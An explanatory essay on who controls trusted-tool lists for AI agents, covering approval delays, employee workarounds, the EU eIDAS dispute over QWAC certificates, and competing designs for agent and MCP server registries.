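The error rates matter most, because they determine whether an administrator is better than the users. A company could measure them by mixing harmless test tools with planted faults into ordinary approval requests and counting how many are approved. Giving the same test tools to several reviewers, or to agents running on different models, would also show how often they make the same mistakes.

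## Who controls the list and what it shuts out

A company could run such tests and find that one administrator judges tools better than anyone else. Employees might still object to that person deciding alone, because whoever keeps the list also decides whose products they may use and how long they must wait for them.

### The gatekeeper's power

Critics of central lists point out that a list's keeper can favor its own products or neglect newcomers even if it never approves a bad tool. For example, GitHub's block-lists can't block GitHub's own built-in server, and Google tolerates fewer mistakes from a certificate authority with few customers. Both rules have sensible explanations, but they favor companies that are already large.

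A curated list is also much smaller than the market. Anthropic's directory had just over 950 servers in July 2026, while the official MCP registry had 21,643 a month later, about 23 times as many. Much of the difference is probably no loss, since many registered servers no longer work. But a good invoice reader for Portuguese tax forms may have only a few hundred possible customers, so the people who run large directories have little reason to review it soon.

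Defenders reply that somebody makes these choices even when there is no list. In November 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* described a default setting, "Allow all," under which a company's own registry only recommends servers to Copilot's users. GitHub therefore made the choice for every company whose administrator kept the default.

If someone has to choose which sources an agent may trust, defenders of central control would rather know who it is. Data Transfer Initiative's *What–or whom–do you trust?* argues that neither blockchains nor open-source code can remove the need to trust somebody, and that the company or person behind an agent is usually what matters. The organization runs its own registry, which checks a service's identity, privacy policy and security credentials, and how it tells users what it does with their data. It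 wants others to build on that registry, so it has a stake in the argument.

Knowing who made a decision doesn't give anyone a way to challenge it. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five agent protocols, including MCP. None had a full procedure for admitting and removing members, or a way to pass a disputed decision to a person. Kang and Diponegoro had in mind groups of agents that make decisions together, but a registry built on these protocols would also have to create its own appeals process. At a minimum, the keeper of a list should give a reason for each refusal, meet a deadline and let someone else hear complaints.

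### Waiting and workarounds

The wait for an approval depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and the reviewers can handle μ a week, with some reviews taking much longer than others. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from request to decision, in weeks, is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the reviewers can handle four requests a week, the average wait is one week when they receive three and five weeks when they receive 3.8. Approval times could therefore rise sharply at a company that adopts agents quickly, even if its reviewers work as fast as before.

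The clerk can't wait five weeks to pay this month's invoices. She might upload them to a free website instead, and then the company's invoices would be in a tool it hadn't reviewed and couldn't revoke. People get around controls that hold up their work. Some Debian packagers turned off signature checks that failed, and Copilot users can bypass GitHub's registry check by editing a file.

Whether workarounds cancel the benefit of a list depends on how common and how dangerous they are. Let a be the chance that an approved tool is bad, b the chance for a tool that employees choose openly when there is no list, and c the chance for a tool they use in secret. If a share w of their use moves to secret tools, the list still reduces the risk as long as:

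w < (b − a) / (c − a)

The earlier comparison used an error rate of 0.2% for the administrator and 1% for users. At those rates, if secret tools are bad 2% of the time, the list helps until about 44% of use has moved to them. If they are bad 5% of the time, the limit falls to 17%. Defenders of the list can therefore accept a fair amount of evasion, but if most people ignore the list, it is worse than having no list.

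If a survey asked employees whether they use unapproved AI, someone who asks a public chatbot to shorten an email and someone who connects an unknown server to the company's mailbox would both answer yes, and some people would deny doing either. Firms that sell monitoring software also have a reason to publish alarming figures. A company would learn more by comparing its network records with its list of approved sources, and by recording how long each approval request waited and whether the employee gave up.

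It could also let employees use a tool in a limited way while they wait. For example, the clerk could start work the same day by running the invoice reader on the company's own machine without network access.

### Europe's dispute with the browser makers

The best-known public dispute over who may keep a list of trusted parties was about web browsers. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that would give governments a say in which certificates browsers recognize.

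The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 created qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs. An ordinary certificate may confirm only that someone controls a domain, whereas a QWAC also names the person or company behind the website. Each member state supervises its own issuers and publishes a trusted list of them, and auditors check the issuers at least every two years. Few websites used QWACs, and browsers did not show users the names. The Commission's proposal for Article 45 of the regulation would require browsers to recognize QWACs and display the names.

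The dispute peaked in November 2023, after negotiators had privately agreed on a near-final text. About 500 security experts, researchers and organizations signed an open letter warning that browsers would have to trust certificate authorities and keys selected by EU governments (Internet Society, *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU’s proposed eIDAS reform*, 2023). A government could then press an authority to certify a false copy of a mail service and read people's messages, as the attackers who used DigiNotar's certificate could do in Iran.

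Browser makers objected too. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) argued that Article 45 would make it harder for browsers to enforce some of their security requirements and could hold back progress for decades. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) described the change as a transfer of the power to decide whom to trust from browsers to governments.

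Supporters thought some transfer of power was overdue. European Signature Dialog (2023), a group that represents issuers, replied that QWACs were nearly ten years old and worked just like other website certificates. It presented them as part of Europe's effort to gain "digital sovereignty" and avoid domination by foreign technology companies. Some issuers also complained that browser makers had no proper legal basis for deciding which authorities to accept. The supporters included Entrust, which Chrome later stopped trusting.

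Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a campaign against the text, pointed out that European Signature Dialog's members made money from QWACs. The browser makers were defending a power they already had.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), made concessions to both sides. Browsers must recognize QWACs and display the names in a user-friendly way, and nobody may impose mandatory requirements on QWACs beyond those in the regulation. A browser maker may take measures against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then explain the measures in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisor must ask the browser maker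 to end the measures. But according to the law's introduction, browser makers remain free to secure connections and check domains however they think best.

Under these rules, Google could probably still have blocked eMudhra's weak keys within two hours and written its letters afterward. It would have more trouble justifying a removal like Entrust's, which followed repeated rule violations rather than a break-in.

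The technical standard settled much of what the law had left open. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, explain that it allows two kinds of certificate:

- A 1-QWAC secures the connection itself. Its issuer must be both on a national trusted list and in the browser's root store.
- A 2-QWAC only establishes who runs the website. The site links it to an ordinary certificate, which secures the connection.

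With either kind, a government can't put an authority into a browser's root store against the browser maker's will. In October 2025 the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) asked the European Commission to change this by stating that issuers did not have to join the browsers' root programs. That December, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (European Commission, 2025) adopted the standard without this change, almost seven months after the legal deadline. The regulation applies from January 6, 2027, five and a half years after the original proposal.

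Browser makers have prepared for that date. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, added the EU's trusted lists to its code as a trust store for QWAC issuers, according to *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome*. Firefox verifies and displays QWACs by default on desktop from version 153, according to Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*.

Dikshit and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and identified 20 main arguments in the dispute, many of which still depend on how browsers and supervisors apply the law. They consider government surveillance a plausible risk, but think public certificate logs would reduce it by exposing false certificates. However, some critics read Article 45 as limiting browsers' right to require these logs, and the technical standard doesn't mention them.

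They also doubt the benefits. By 2020 all the major browsers had removed a similar display of company names, after studies found that it did little for users. Neither kind of QWAC gives issuers the new route into browsers that supporters hoped would increase competition.

The names may be more useful to software than to people. The experts mostly valued QWACs as a reliable way for machines to identify an organization. The clerk's agent could check the legal name in a supplier's certificate against the company's records every time, and reject a lookalike site whose certificate has a different name or no name.

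### Who admits, vouches and removes

Europe's trusted lists form a federation, in which several bodies keep their own lists and recognize one another's entries. Many designers of agent registries favor a similar arrangement because it would prevent any single company from controlling the whole market.

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five designs. They conclude that central registries are simpler to run but create single points of failure and make it hard to leave a supplier. Some of them help to build two of the decentralized designs, AGNTCY and NANDA, so their preference is not surprising. The table divides the official MCP Registry from the private registries that companies build on it:

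| Design | Who admits an entry | Who vouches for it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The registry, once the publisher has proved who owns the name | GitHub or the domain's records, for the name only | The registry's operators, from their own catalogue |
| Private MCP registry | The company's administrators | The same administrators | The administrators, for their own staff |
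| A2A agent card | The publisher | The publisher, plus a certificate authority for the domain | The publisher; others can only ignore it |
| AGNTCY directory | Each directory's operator | Whoever signed the record | Each operator, from its own directory |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company, when its staff create an agent | The company and Microsoft | The company's administrators |
| NANDA | The registry that signs the index entry | Organizations that issue signed credentials | The registry, for the entry; the issuer, for a credential |

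To publish in the official MCP Registry, a developer signs in through GitHub. If the server's name includes a domain, the developer must also prove control of that domain by adding a record to it. The registry stores descriptions of servers but not their code, which stays in places such as npm and PyPI. Other programs copy the registry and pass it on to their users, so a server that the registry's operators remove can remain in those copies until the next update.

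Google developed the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol so that agents can give each other tasks. An agent's owner describes its skills in a small file, the agent card, at a standard address on the owner's website. As Kang and Diponegoro point out, an agent "exists" in A2A as soon as someone publishes its card. This means nobody can keep a new agent out, but its claims also go unchecked. Even this design depends on a central list, because other agents use the website's certificate to confirm that the card comes from that domain.

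AGNTCY's directory has no central server. Each record's address is a fingerprint of its contents, so changing the record changes its address, and a table shared among the directories shows which of them hold a copy. A signature made through sigstore shows who produced the record. An operator can leave its directory open or admit only approved partners. No operator can delete the copies that others hold, which protects developers from unfair removal but also makes a malicious record harder to withdraw. Because sigstore is partly centralized, Singh and colleagues suggest adding records on a blockchain, for example through ERC-8004.

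Microsoft Entra Agent ID instead keeps track of a company's own agents. When staff create an agent with Microsoft's tools, it appears automatically in the company's directory, and administrators can manage it much like an employee's account. The directory gives them the list of agents they need when they have to block a source everywhere, but they can't use it to judge whether an outside invoice reader is safe.

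NANDA separates an agent's name from the evidence about it. A signed entry of at most 120 bytes shows where to find the agent's details, and outside organizations sign credentials for particular statements, such as that the agent has passed an audit. Many of these credentials expire within five minutes, and an issuer can revoke one sooner. Singh and colleagues say revocation takes less than a second, but that speed helps only if the clerk's agent checks the credential each time. Because the credentials are short-lived, an issuer's outage could soon stop honest agents from working. Somebody still has to decide which issuers to believe, so NANDA's users will need something like a root store.

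### Does federation spread control or add mistakes?

Critics of federation argue that every new member is another party that can be careless, corrupt or hacked. Supporters reply that each member has less power, and that a developer refused by one member can try another. Which side is right depends largely on who accepts whose approvals.

Suppose a bad tool applies to ten registries that each serve 100 clerks, and each registry has an independent 1% chance of approving it:

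| Arrangement | Chance that any clerk is exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One central list for all 1,000 clerks | 1% | 10 |
| Ten lists, each for its own clerks | 9.6% | 10 |
| Ten lists, where one approval counts for everyone | 9.6% | 96 |

Separate lists leave the average unchanged, as separate users do. If every registry accepts every other registry's approvals, the average is almost ten times as high. Europe's trusted lists work this way, since browsers must recognize a QWAC whichever member state supervises its issuer. The root-store requirement is therefore an important safeguard, because it prevents a careless supervisor in one country from single-handedly enabling secure connections to a false site.

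Supporters can answer that a federation doesn't have to recognize everything automatically. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) proposes dividing the work so that no operator holds all the power. Registrars check an applicant's evidence, but a separate service called Root decides whether to accept the applicant. Discovery services, which help people find agents, may show only agents in the fields they are authorized to cover. A registrar or discovery service needs an active entry in a record kept by a governing committee and a credential from Root.

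A dishonest registrar acting alone would have difficulty getting a bad agent through this system. But Root accepts or rejects every agent in its network and controls the categories that people use to search. An invoice-reading agent that fits none of those categories could be hard to find even after Root had accepted it. Xu expects separate networks to recognize one another eventually, which would again raise the question of whose approvals count.

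Critics can also point to PGP's keyservers, where nobody could make every operator install a fix. Supporters can reply that the keyservers' designers deliberately ruled out deletion, and that a new federation could agree in advance on how to withdraw a tool and expel a member. Kang and Diponegoro's comparison suggests that the protocols don't yet contain such rules, so the members would have to write them.

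Having many schemes also creates problems. The Data Transfer Initiative lists at least six projects that give agents an identity or help others find them, including an Estonian government scheme and a Google-led directory. It complains that these projects often confuse finding an agent with identifying it, and leave unclear who has to trust whom. Without a single gatekeeper, a small developer might have to register with several of them, which would mean a lot of paperwork.

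Many companies could get most of the benefits of federation by letting their own teams add to a central list. If A is the company's allow-list, T a team's additions and D the company's block-list, the team may use:

(A ∪ T) \ D

The accounts department could approve a new currency service that morning, and a mistake would expose only that department. The administrators could still withdraw the service from everyone at once by adding it to D.

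Some rules should apply to every team without exception. A team under pressure at the end of the month is most likely to approve a tool too quickly, and a thief who wants to change bank account details will probably write to that team first. The company could let the accounts department choose its own invoice reader but keep central control of supplier records and payment limits.
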